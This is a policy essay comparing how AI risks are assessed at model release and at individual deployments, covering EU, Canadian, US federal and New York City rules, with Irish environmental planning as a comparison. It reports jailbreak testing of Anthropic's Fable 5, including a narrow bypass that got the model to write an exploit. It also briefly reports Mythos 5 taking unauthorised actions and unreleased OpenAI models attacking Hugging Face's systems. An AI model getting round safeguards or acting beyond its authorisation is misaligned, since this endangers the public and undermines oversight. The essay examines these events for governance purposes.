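Release is often a series of decisions. A developer may start with selected users, then sell access through an interface that other companies' software can call, then open the model to everyone. Some developers also publish the weights. The Code lists widening access gradually as a safeguard, because the developer can watch how a small group uses the model before admitting more people.

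| Stage | Can the developer reverse it? | Assessment under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users | Yes, and it knows who they are | Probably the full assessment, if it supplies any of them commercially in the EU |
| Paid interface | Yes, but customers' products may stop working | An update if wider use materially undermines the case for safety |
| General access | Yes, with disruption to many more people | The same |
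| Downloadable weights | No, because others hold copies | The same, with safeguards suited to this form of release |

The full assessment probably falls at the first stage, when the decision is easiest to reverse. Publishing the weights is irreversible, but the Code does not clearly require a new full assessment beforehand. The duty to finish an update first applies to deliberate changes to the model, and a company could argue that it is publishing the same model in another form. However, under the Code a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and its safeguards should suit the method of distribution. Naming the publication of weights as a trigger would be simpler.

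A new assessment could reach a very different answer, because many safeguards stop working once the weights are published. A filter on the company's servers doesn't apply to a copy on somebody else's computer. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model work in most situations, but that determined users can restore the knowledge with further training. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable for complex subjects such as science and engineering. A developer has to choose that method before training, so an assessment attached to the publication of weights may come too late for this safeguard.

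### Releases that developers restricted

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general sale. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too great a cyber risk for public release.

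According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. It also set its filters to block many probably harmless requests, so that a small breach would be less likely to reach anything dangerous.

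In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that the company had found its filters against misuse "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the pretraining delay does not affect models already on sale.

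The pause is good evidence that assessing a model at release can change a decision. Anthropic examined a specific safeguard, found it inadequate and accepted a commercial cost. But the passage gives no test results and doesn't define the standard the filters had to meet, so outsiders can't judge how far short they fell or what would justify ending the pause.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

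A week before Fable 5 went on sale, the US government had begun to take a larger part in model releases. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director would make the final decision on which models the framework covered, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

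On 12 June, long before those tests were due, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order seems to have been based on a single report. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export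 Controls Directive”*.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had consistently held that remote access to software on a company's servers was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

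After the order, Anthropic made a fuller assessment by testing whether other models could do what the Amazon report described. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the one exploit. This comparison should have come first, because an assessor needs to know what the bypass adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic could have answered that question before the government withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users.

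Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, and its critics also had a reasonable argument. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards, since Anthropic considered the unprotected version too dangerous to release. If people could easily get past the safeguards, the government would have had grounds to step in, as it might with any dangerous technology. One narrow bypass was weak evidence that the safeguards were easy to get past, but officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious it was.

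Anthropic has since proposed such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would give companies and officials a common trigger for reassessing a model after release.

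The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Even a 1% failure rate could matter, because someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Anthropic maintains that the replies that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. It reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

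The department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

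### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and it continued testing during the preview. It objected to making such a process the long-term default because the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. On 8 July, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would become generally available the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied having cleared the release and said that "no such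 permission is required or granted".

This sequence was better than Fable 5's, because officials saw the capabilities before the public did and no customer lost a product. But the preview lasted only 13 days, and neither side published findings explaining why the model needed restricting in June or why it was ready in July. The delay may have given cyber defenders a useful head start or achieved very little.

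The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary system de facto involuntary licensing, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same view. The Center's paper notes that the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it. A developer can't prepare for an assessment if it doesn't know the criteria, and without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

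### What testing before release can miss

Even in a well-run process, testers have to guess how a model will later be used. The Code asks companies to test a model in the conditions they expect and to record their assumptions about how people will use it. A developer can test whether its model gives sound answers about chest pain, but it can't test whether a particular clinic will let the model decide which patients to see first.

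Some harm also builds up over many conversations. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate chats with ChatGPT, in which the model mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Tests that score one short exchange at a time could miss a pattern like this. The company can look for it after release, which is one reason the Code requires monitoring at that stage.

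Testers can also focus on the wrong danger. The thousands of hours spent on Fable 5's safeguards mainly addressed people who might misuse the model. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents it had disclosed in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. A filter designed to stop malicious users does little to stop a model from doing harm while pursuing a legitimate task.

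Some harm happens before there is a release to assess. OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face's systems, and a thief could copy a model's weights during training, before there is a Model Report.

Defenders of release-level assessment can reply that no other level combines as much knowledge with as much control. Before training, a developer can stop a model but has only forecasts of what it will do. A hospital using the model knows its own patients and staff far better than the developer does, but can't retrain the model or withdraw it from anyone else. At release, the developer has a finished model to test and can change, restrict or withhold it. The developer can also keep control after release, as Anthropic did in June when it cut off every user of two models.

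I find this reply convincing for harms that outside users cause with models hosted on a developer's own servers. I find it less convincing on whether the developer would be willing to use its control, because by then it has paid for the training run and may have promised customers a launch date. CSET warns that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution.

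## Single deployments

A city housing office that uses AI to sort applications can't retrain the model, but it can choose another product, limit what staff use the AI for, add checks or do without AI. It knows things the developer doesn't, such as which applicants struggle with English, how many files an officer handles in a day, how often the current procedure goes wrong, and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

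These local facts can determine whether a model helps or harms. Suppose a model recommends refusing 4% of valid applications. In one office, officers have twenty minutes for each file and catch three-quarters of these errors, so 1% of valid applications are wrongly refused. In another, officers have two minutes and catch one error in ten, so 3.6% are wrongly refused. If officers in both offices wrongly refuse 2% when working without AI, the model halves the errors in the first office and nearly doubles them in the second, even though the developer's tests would show 4% for both.

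### Two assessments in the EU

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for an AI system between its provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must add safeguards, test the system before selling it, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. If the remaining risks are unacceptable, the system doesn't meet the Act's requirements and the provider may not sell it.

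Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, even though the Act classes hiring tools as high-risk.

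The deployer describes how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It identifies the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, taking into account what the provider has told it. It also describes its human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard form.

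Article 27 doesn't require a deployer to cancel the deployment after a bad result, get the authority's approval, or compare the system with the existing procedure or any alternative. A council could report a serious risk of wrongful refusals, describe its complaints desk, and start using the system the next day without breaching this article, though it might breach other laws.

A council that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for deciding benefit claims may have both sets of duties. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, so the council would have to manage the risks of a model it didn't build.

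Neither Article 9 nor Article 27 applies yet, so evidence on how such assessments work has to come from elsewhere. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says the delay is meant to allow time to prepare technical standards, guidelines and national authorities.

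### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has required its federal departments to assess automated decision systems since April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another named person, responsible. The department fills in a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into operation. The second assessment checks that the answers match what the department built, and the department publishes the result. It must then update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

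The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores a system on 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four impact levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

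Higher impact levels bring stricter requirements, including for peer review and human involvement in decisions. Reviewers can come from other government bodies, universities, civil society or private companies, according to guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025). Even a Level IV score doesn't in itself prohibit a system.

An imaginary benefits agency buys access to a general-purpose model. The model reads claimants' letters and medical documents and recommends whether to pay, refuse or investigate each claim, and an officer makes the decision. The points below are invented, but the maximums are real.

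| Area | Facts likely to matter | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Many claimants have disabilities or belong to disadvantaged groups | 13 | 22 |
| System | An outside supplier developed the model | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Nobody can fully explain how the model reaches a recommendation | 11 | 15 |
| Decision | The claim determines whether someone receives income support | 3 | 8 |
| Impact | A wrong refusal could cost a claimant the rent and take months to reverse | 28 | 52 |
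| Data | The model reads medical and financial information | 32 | 55 |
| Total | | 96 | 169 |

The agency's risk score is 96 out of 169, or 56.8%, which is Level III. If it has earned 58 of the 77 mitigation points, or 75%, it gets no deduction. Four more points, for consulting claimants' groups and recording how it will deal with their concerns, would bring it to 62, just over 80%, and reduce its risk score by 15% to 81.6. That is 48.3%, or Level II, so the agency would face lighter requirements for the same model.

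A worse problem is that agencies must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. If the supplier won't disclose how it trained the model, and the agency's score drops by 12 points as a result, the total is 84, or 49.7%, which is also Level II. The agency then faces lighter duties because it knows less. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would encourage agencies to question suppliers before signing a contract.

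The weighting is also debatable. Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about impact. A system that scored zero on the data questions could get at most 114 points, or 67%, so it could never reach Level IV, however badly it might hurt people.

Publication lets outsiders examine the answers. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an Employment Insurance tool, the department explains that a model will pick out the recalculations that matter most to claimants or the programme, so officers can deal with those first. The points for each answer appear beside it. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* also has results for a veterans' mental health benefit and for ArriveCAN's system for recognising proof of vaccination.

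These documents can't show how often an assessment stops a bad project. A department doesn't have to publish its assessment until a system is about to go into operation, so it can drop a project after the first questionnaire without publishing anything. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated revisions to the scheme's criteria and scoring in light of experience, but a better questionnaire is not evidence that the systems it assesses have improved.

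### The American rules for federal agencies

US federal civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It sets out seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

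The agency first tests the system. An agency without access to the model can query the supplier's service and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and collect the results. Before deployment, the agency writes an impact assessment, which must compare the expected benefits with the existing process and consider the effects of both using and not using AI. The assessment also covers data quality, privacy, civil rights, costs and plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The other five practices are monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and feedback from the public.

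M-25-21 also has the firmest consequence of the three schemes. An agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply with the minimum practices, and must stop if it can't properly reduce the risks. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on that system and its setting, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still justified. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

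Even so, an American version of the benefits agency might not need a waiver, because it could argue that the officer's judgement is the principal basis for each decision and that the model only helps. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but the agency judges how much the model's recommendation counts.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop the uses that didn't comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance information for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The State Department had retired one use that was in a pilot earlier in the year, and the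 Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short.

These are the clearest examples of AI uses that organisations dropped under an assessment rule, but they are weak evidence that assessment findings changed decisions. The agencies didn't publish what the assessments had found, and an official might retire a little-used tool simply to avoid the paperwork. According to FedScoop, Labor keeps its impact assessment forms in what it calls a "secure repository", whereas a Canadian department would have to publish them.

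Other agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Energy Department did it for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. Some reclassification is probably right, since an office assistant that drafts e-mails doesn't decide anyone's rights. But the agency that decides whether to reclassify a system also benefits from doing so.

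The national figures suggest that this discretion matters. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory, of which about 430 (12%) were high-impact. Another 110 uses fell into categories presumed to be high-impact, but agencies decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution found that many agencies cited the "principal basis" test as the reason, and called the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, suggested asking instead whether AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer.

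FedScoop found hardly any waivers. It described one, in which the Energy Department waived independent review for a document search tool even though it didn't class the tool as high-impact. The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets law enforcement agents photograph people and match their faces against a database.

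General-purpose chatbots are hard to fit into an inventory of uses. More than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to one, according to an OMB official. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. If a benefits officer pastes a claimant's letter into the office chatbot and asks whether the claim is valid, the agency has a new deployment that nobody in charge decided on and that may not appear in its inventory.

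### New York City's hiring audits

New York City applies a narrower rule to private employers. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and they have notified candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the most favoured group's, much as Bommasani and colleagues did for pymetrics. Employers must publish the results each year, but the law doesn't require them to act on a low ratio.

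Early compliance was hard to find. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider can't tell whether the others broke the law, didn't use such tools, or decided that their tools didn't play a large enough part in the decision to be covered.

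The state comptroller's office later audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Its auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city has promised improvements.

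So weak enforcement caused part of the low compliance, and a more active inspector could correct that. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it wouldn't by itself make employers fix or abandon a biased tool. Neither the student survey nor the comptroller's review measured whether any employer did.

### Maven and the school in Minab

A supplier may know very little about what a customer does with its model. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

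Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He maintained that the military's use of Claude didn't violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

Officials involved in a Pentagon review told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, including outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The review was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*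 (2026).

Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software can work as designed on old records while the people using it trust the result too much. No test of Claude before its release could have revealed that the military's information about one building in Minab was out of date. The military could have checked the age of its records and how long its analysts had to verify each target. It struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Analysts presumably had longer than that for each target, since many teams would have worked in parallel on targets prepared earlier, but only the military knows how long.

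Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that by October the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Replacing the model would not by itself correct an old record or give an analyst more time. M-25-21 also wouldn't have required an assessment of these matters, because it excludes AI in national security systems, which other policies govern.

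### The burden on deployers

If thousands of organisations buy the same AI system and each has to assess it, much of the work will be repeated. Suppose 2,000 councils each spend ten working days assessing the same benefits tool. That comes to 20,000 days, or about 90 years of work for one person. If each council spends eight of its ten days on questions about the product itself, 16,000 of those days go on answering much the same questions.

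Many of the answers may also be poor. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends a team drawn from eight kinds of role, including AI practitioners, security staff, lawyers and people who know the service. One person may fill several roles, and in a small public body may have to fill nearly all of them. The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two scores. A catastrophe with a 1% chance scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a trivial fault that is almost certain (5 × 1 = 5). An experienced assessor would treat these risks very differently, but someone filling in the workbook for the first time might not.

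Researchers at MIT used a language model to analyse a large collection of AI governance documents, and found that the documents mention risks most often at the stages of deployment and operation. Deployers therefore face much of the demand for assessment, although they often have the least expertise in AI.

This argument is strong against making every council investigate how a model works, but much weaker against asking a council about its own staff and claimants. A manager doesn't need machine learning training to find out how many minutes officers have for each file, whether the refusal letter explains how to appeal, or how often appeals succeed. Only the council can answer these questions, and doing so might take two of the ten days.

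The European and American rules both allow less repeated work for similar deployments. Article 27 lets a deployer rely on its own earlier assessments, or on the provider's, in "similar cases". M-25-21 directs agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for uses with closely related settings and substantially similar risks. But it is hard to tell which cases are similar. The two housing offices described earlier use the same model for the same purpose and might serve similar applicants, yet one wrongly refuses 1% of valid applications and the other 3.6%. Before relying on the first office's assessment, the second would need to measure how many of the model's errors its own officers catch.

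## Passing findings between levels without needless repetition

The second housing office has to study its own officers, but it can take the model's error rate from the developer if its applicants resemble the people in the developer's tests. Environmental planners have tried to divide work this way for decades, with mixed results.

### What can pass between levels

Planners working on a strategy can pass data on to later projects. On the Shannon estuary, in the west of Ireland, public bodies continued their bird surveys after adopting a plan for the area. According to González Del Campo and colleagues, this gives later projects information they would be delayed without.

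Planners can also hand down choices they have already made. The study for a new bridge over the River Suir in Waterford didn't compare other locations, because three earlier plans had fixed the site. Planners can attach conditions, as Waterford did when it required a minimum energy rating for new council houses. And they can pass on questions they couldn't answer. The planners of the Ulster Canal restoration couldn't predict its effects on protected sites without a detailed design, so they listed what the project team would have to investigate.

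This kind of handover affected an application to build 90 houses in a wood in Tramore, County Waterford. The planner handling the application looked up the SEA of the local plan, which listed the wood as a site of local biodiversity interest and recommended a detailed tree survey. The planner's report cited the SEA, and the SEA's mitigation measures influenced the project's.

Information can also travel upward, usually as monitoring results but sometimes as feedback on the plan's own rules. At Cherrywood, a large development zone in south Dublin, officials checked every project against the plan's mitigation measures. They found there were too many to check efficiently, and the council began drafting an amendment to reduce the number of biodiversity objectives while keeping the same protection.

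### The Irish study

Those examples come from a 2021 study by González Del Campo and colleagues, who interviewed 28 experts, half of them working in Ireland. They also reviewed 9 strategic assessments and 12 project assessments for signs that one level had influenced the other. The assessments formed seven linked groups covering waste, transport, land use, recreation and energy.

| Link between levels | Where the researchers found it |
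|---|---|
| Strategic choices shaped the project's alternatives | 9 of 12 project assessments |
| Strategic mitigation influenced the project's mitigation | 4 of 12 |
| Strategic monitoring influenced the project's monitoring | 2 of 12 |
| Strategic scoping influenced the project's scoping | 2 of 12 |
| Findings from lower levels informed the strategic assessment | 3 of 9 strategic assessments, and only minimally |

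The figures suggest that the Glenmore developer's selective use of the county's SEA was common. Accepting an SEA's choice of location saves a developer the work of comparing sites, whereas adopting its mitigation measures usually costs money. The strategic assessors weren't entirely to blame for the low figure on mitigation, since six of the nine SEAs set measures for later plans or projects. They were more at fault on monitoring, because only one of the nine tied its programme to particular projects.

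The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately looked for examples of good practice. Half of the projects were in Clare or Waterford, so the twelve cases aren't independent. The 9 out of 12 may well overstate how good Irish practice is. The low figures are more informative. Only two of these twelve favourable examples had linked monitoring, so ordinary projects probably do no better.

The method could also have missed some influence. Several consultants said they check a project against the plan and rarely open the SEA behind it, and one saw "no need for a direct EIA–SEA link" for that reason. If the planners had copied an SEA condition into the plan, a developer could have obeyed it without citing the SEA. This only works if the planners do copy it. Another consultant asked why a developer should follow an SEA that the planners had ignored.

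### Why findings get lost

Some projects arrive before the plan that should have guided them. Others are of a kind that nobody foresaw when writing the plan, so its assessor couldn't have set conditions for them. González Del Campo and colleagues give the example of mobile phone masts.

Irish SEAs typically come several years before the project assessments, so much of their data may be out of date by then. One consultant wondered why anyone would rely on water quality figures quoted in an SEA when the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the original figures, which may be newer: "It is less of a risk." Another would not use raw data from a project study without verifying it, because consultants may have to defend their figures at a public hearing. Repeating work can therefore be a sensible precaution for the person who has to sign the report, even if it looks needless from outside.

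The people involved often don't talk to each other. Many Irish councils have one team for writing plans and another for judging applications, and consultants tend to specialise in SEA or EIA. Several private-sector interviewees took a while to grasp what tiering meant. A public-sector interviewee said that some councils avoid hiring environmental specialists because "they are afraid they will find things they do not want to find".

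The law helps only a little. As Thérivel and González Del Campo note, the EIA Directive requires developers to take into account the available results of other assessments, "with a view to avoiding duplication". A developer can cite that wording to justify skipping a comparison of sites, but it doesn't clearly oblige anyone to adopt the SEA's mitigation measures.

### Conditional instructions

Of the international experts in the study, only the Americans knew of tiering that worked regularly. One of their methods can work even when different agencies write the strategic assessment and the later one. The strategic assessors don't know exactly where a railway will run, so they write instructions that apply if it runs near something sensitive.

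One instruction might require the project team to consult the wildlife agency whenever the line comes within half a mile of a wetland, and to agree on mitigation with the agency. Another might require the team to avoid historic buildings and, where it can't, to evaluate them by a set procedure. A third could prescribe the look and materials of every station and require a more detailed assessment of any station that departs from them.

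An instruction like this is easier to act on than a promise to "consider wetlands at the project stage", because the project team can measure half a mile and knows what to do next. The strategic assessors supply the general knowledge and the project team supplies the local facts, so neither has to do the other's job. Writing such instructions takes more work at the start, which is easier to justify when the same agency saves the time later. It can also be overdone, as Cherrywood's officials discovered.

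AI developers could write instructions of the same form. A developer that sells a model for sorting applications doesn't know how busy a council's officers are, but it knows that the model makes mistakes that officers must catch. It could write, "If officers have less than five minutes for each file, measure how many of the model's errors they catch before relying on the model." That instruction would have alerted the second housing office, whose officers have two minutes for each file, even if the developer didn't know the office existed.

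The developer might resist, because a condition like this draws attention to a weakness in the product. It would also have to base the five-minute figure on evidence, perhaps from trials in several offices, and a badly chosen figure would falsely reassure an office that has six minutes.

### How long a finding remains valid

American law limits how long an agency can rely on a programme-level study without reviewing it. The limit was five years, with an exception for substantial new information, in the US Code as govinfo published it in March 2026. It may have changed since then, because President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large rewrite of federal permitting law, on 3 December 2026. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that opponents of an environmental review now have 150 days to sue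 instead of up to six years. Generally, only people who raised the issue during the public comment period can sue, and a court that finds a flaw must send the review back to the agency while the project goes ahead.

If the five-year rule still applies and the 150 days start when a programme-level study is approved, an agency could rely on that study for more than four and a half years after the last chance to challenge it directly. People who live beside a later project may not have known that the national programme would affect them when the agency was taking comments on it.

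Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), written before the bill passed, that the bill "aims to freeze federal analysis in time". The group welcomed the provisions on the electricity grid but objected that changes to several statutes would prohibit agencies from considering new information, including new science.

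The law's supporters can point to the delays caused by drawn-out review. Joule Post cites research by the think tank Resources for the Future, which found that energy projects took 53 months to start operating if opponents challenged them in court and 38 months if not. Lawsuits may not have caused the whole difference, since opponents presumably challenge the more contentious projects. But developers do need to know at some point that a question is closed.

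Five years would be far too long for AI, because an assessment from December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would still be usable now. The EU's Code of Practice lets signatories avoid repeating assessments that are still valid, but it sets a much shorter limit of six months for updating Model Reports. Each report also lists failure conditions, which is an improvement on the American rule, under which people can argue afterwards about whether new information was "substantial".

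The weak point is that the company judges whether its own earlier work is still valid. A spot check would reduce the need to trust that judgement. If a company wanted to reuse last year's results on 1,000 test questions for an updated model, it could rerun 50 of the questions, chosen at random. If the update had changed the outcome on 10% of the questions, the chance of the sample including at least one of them would be about 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the company would have to run each question several times. Even so, the check would take much less work than a full repeat, and an outsider could do it.

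### What developers hand down

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, is the closest AI law comes to a duty to pass findings down. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems, so that those companies can understand the models' capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal obligations. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

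Annex XII of the Act sets out the minimum information the developer must pass on. This includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its size and licence, how it connects to other software, and information about the data used for training and testing. The developer therefore passes on some conditions, through the acceptable-use policy, as well as information.

The annex doesn't expressly require test results, error rates or a list of what the developer left untested. A developer could hardly explain a model's limitations without mentioning some of these, but it can choose which. The Act does require developers of models with systemic risk to document their evaluation results, but for the AI Office rather than for the companies that build on the model.

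Most deployers also have no right to the documentation. A firm that builds recruitment software on a general-purpose model is entitled to it, but the employer that buys the software is not. Article 13 is meant to fill this gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions describing the system's accuracy, its known risks and the human oversight it needs. Like Articles 9 and 27, it won't apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027. Until then, a council that wants this information from a supplier has to rely mainly on its contract.

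Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, what they found and which safeguards they added. Anyone can read a system card, so readers don't depend on others to pass the findings on. But system cards tend to focus on the dangers in the developer's safety framework. A benefits agency would learn much more from a model's error rate on scanned medical letters than from its score on hacking tasks, but the developer has probably never measured that error rate.

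Deployers could also use the list of failure conditions in the Code's Model Report. Suppose a company's case depends on people using its model for short tasks under supervision. A hospital that let the model run unsupervised overnight would be the first to know that this condition no longer held. But the report goes to the AI Office, and the hospital may never see the list.

It is unclear how much of this deployers receive or how they use it. Buyers sometimes have a reason not to find out. In Canada, a department can get a lower risk score if it doesn't know how a supplier trained its model. If deployers behave like the Irish wind developers, they will quote the parts of a system card that save them work and ignore the parts that create more. A researcher could test this with a method like that of González Del Campo and colleagues, by going through Canada's published questionnaires and counting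 how many measures came from a supplier's documents.

### What comes back up

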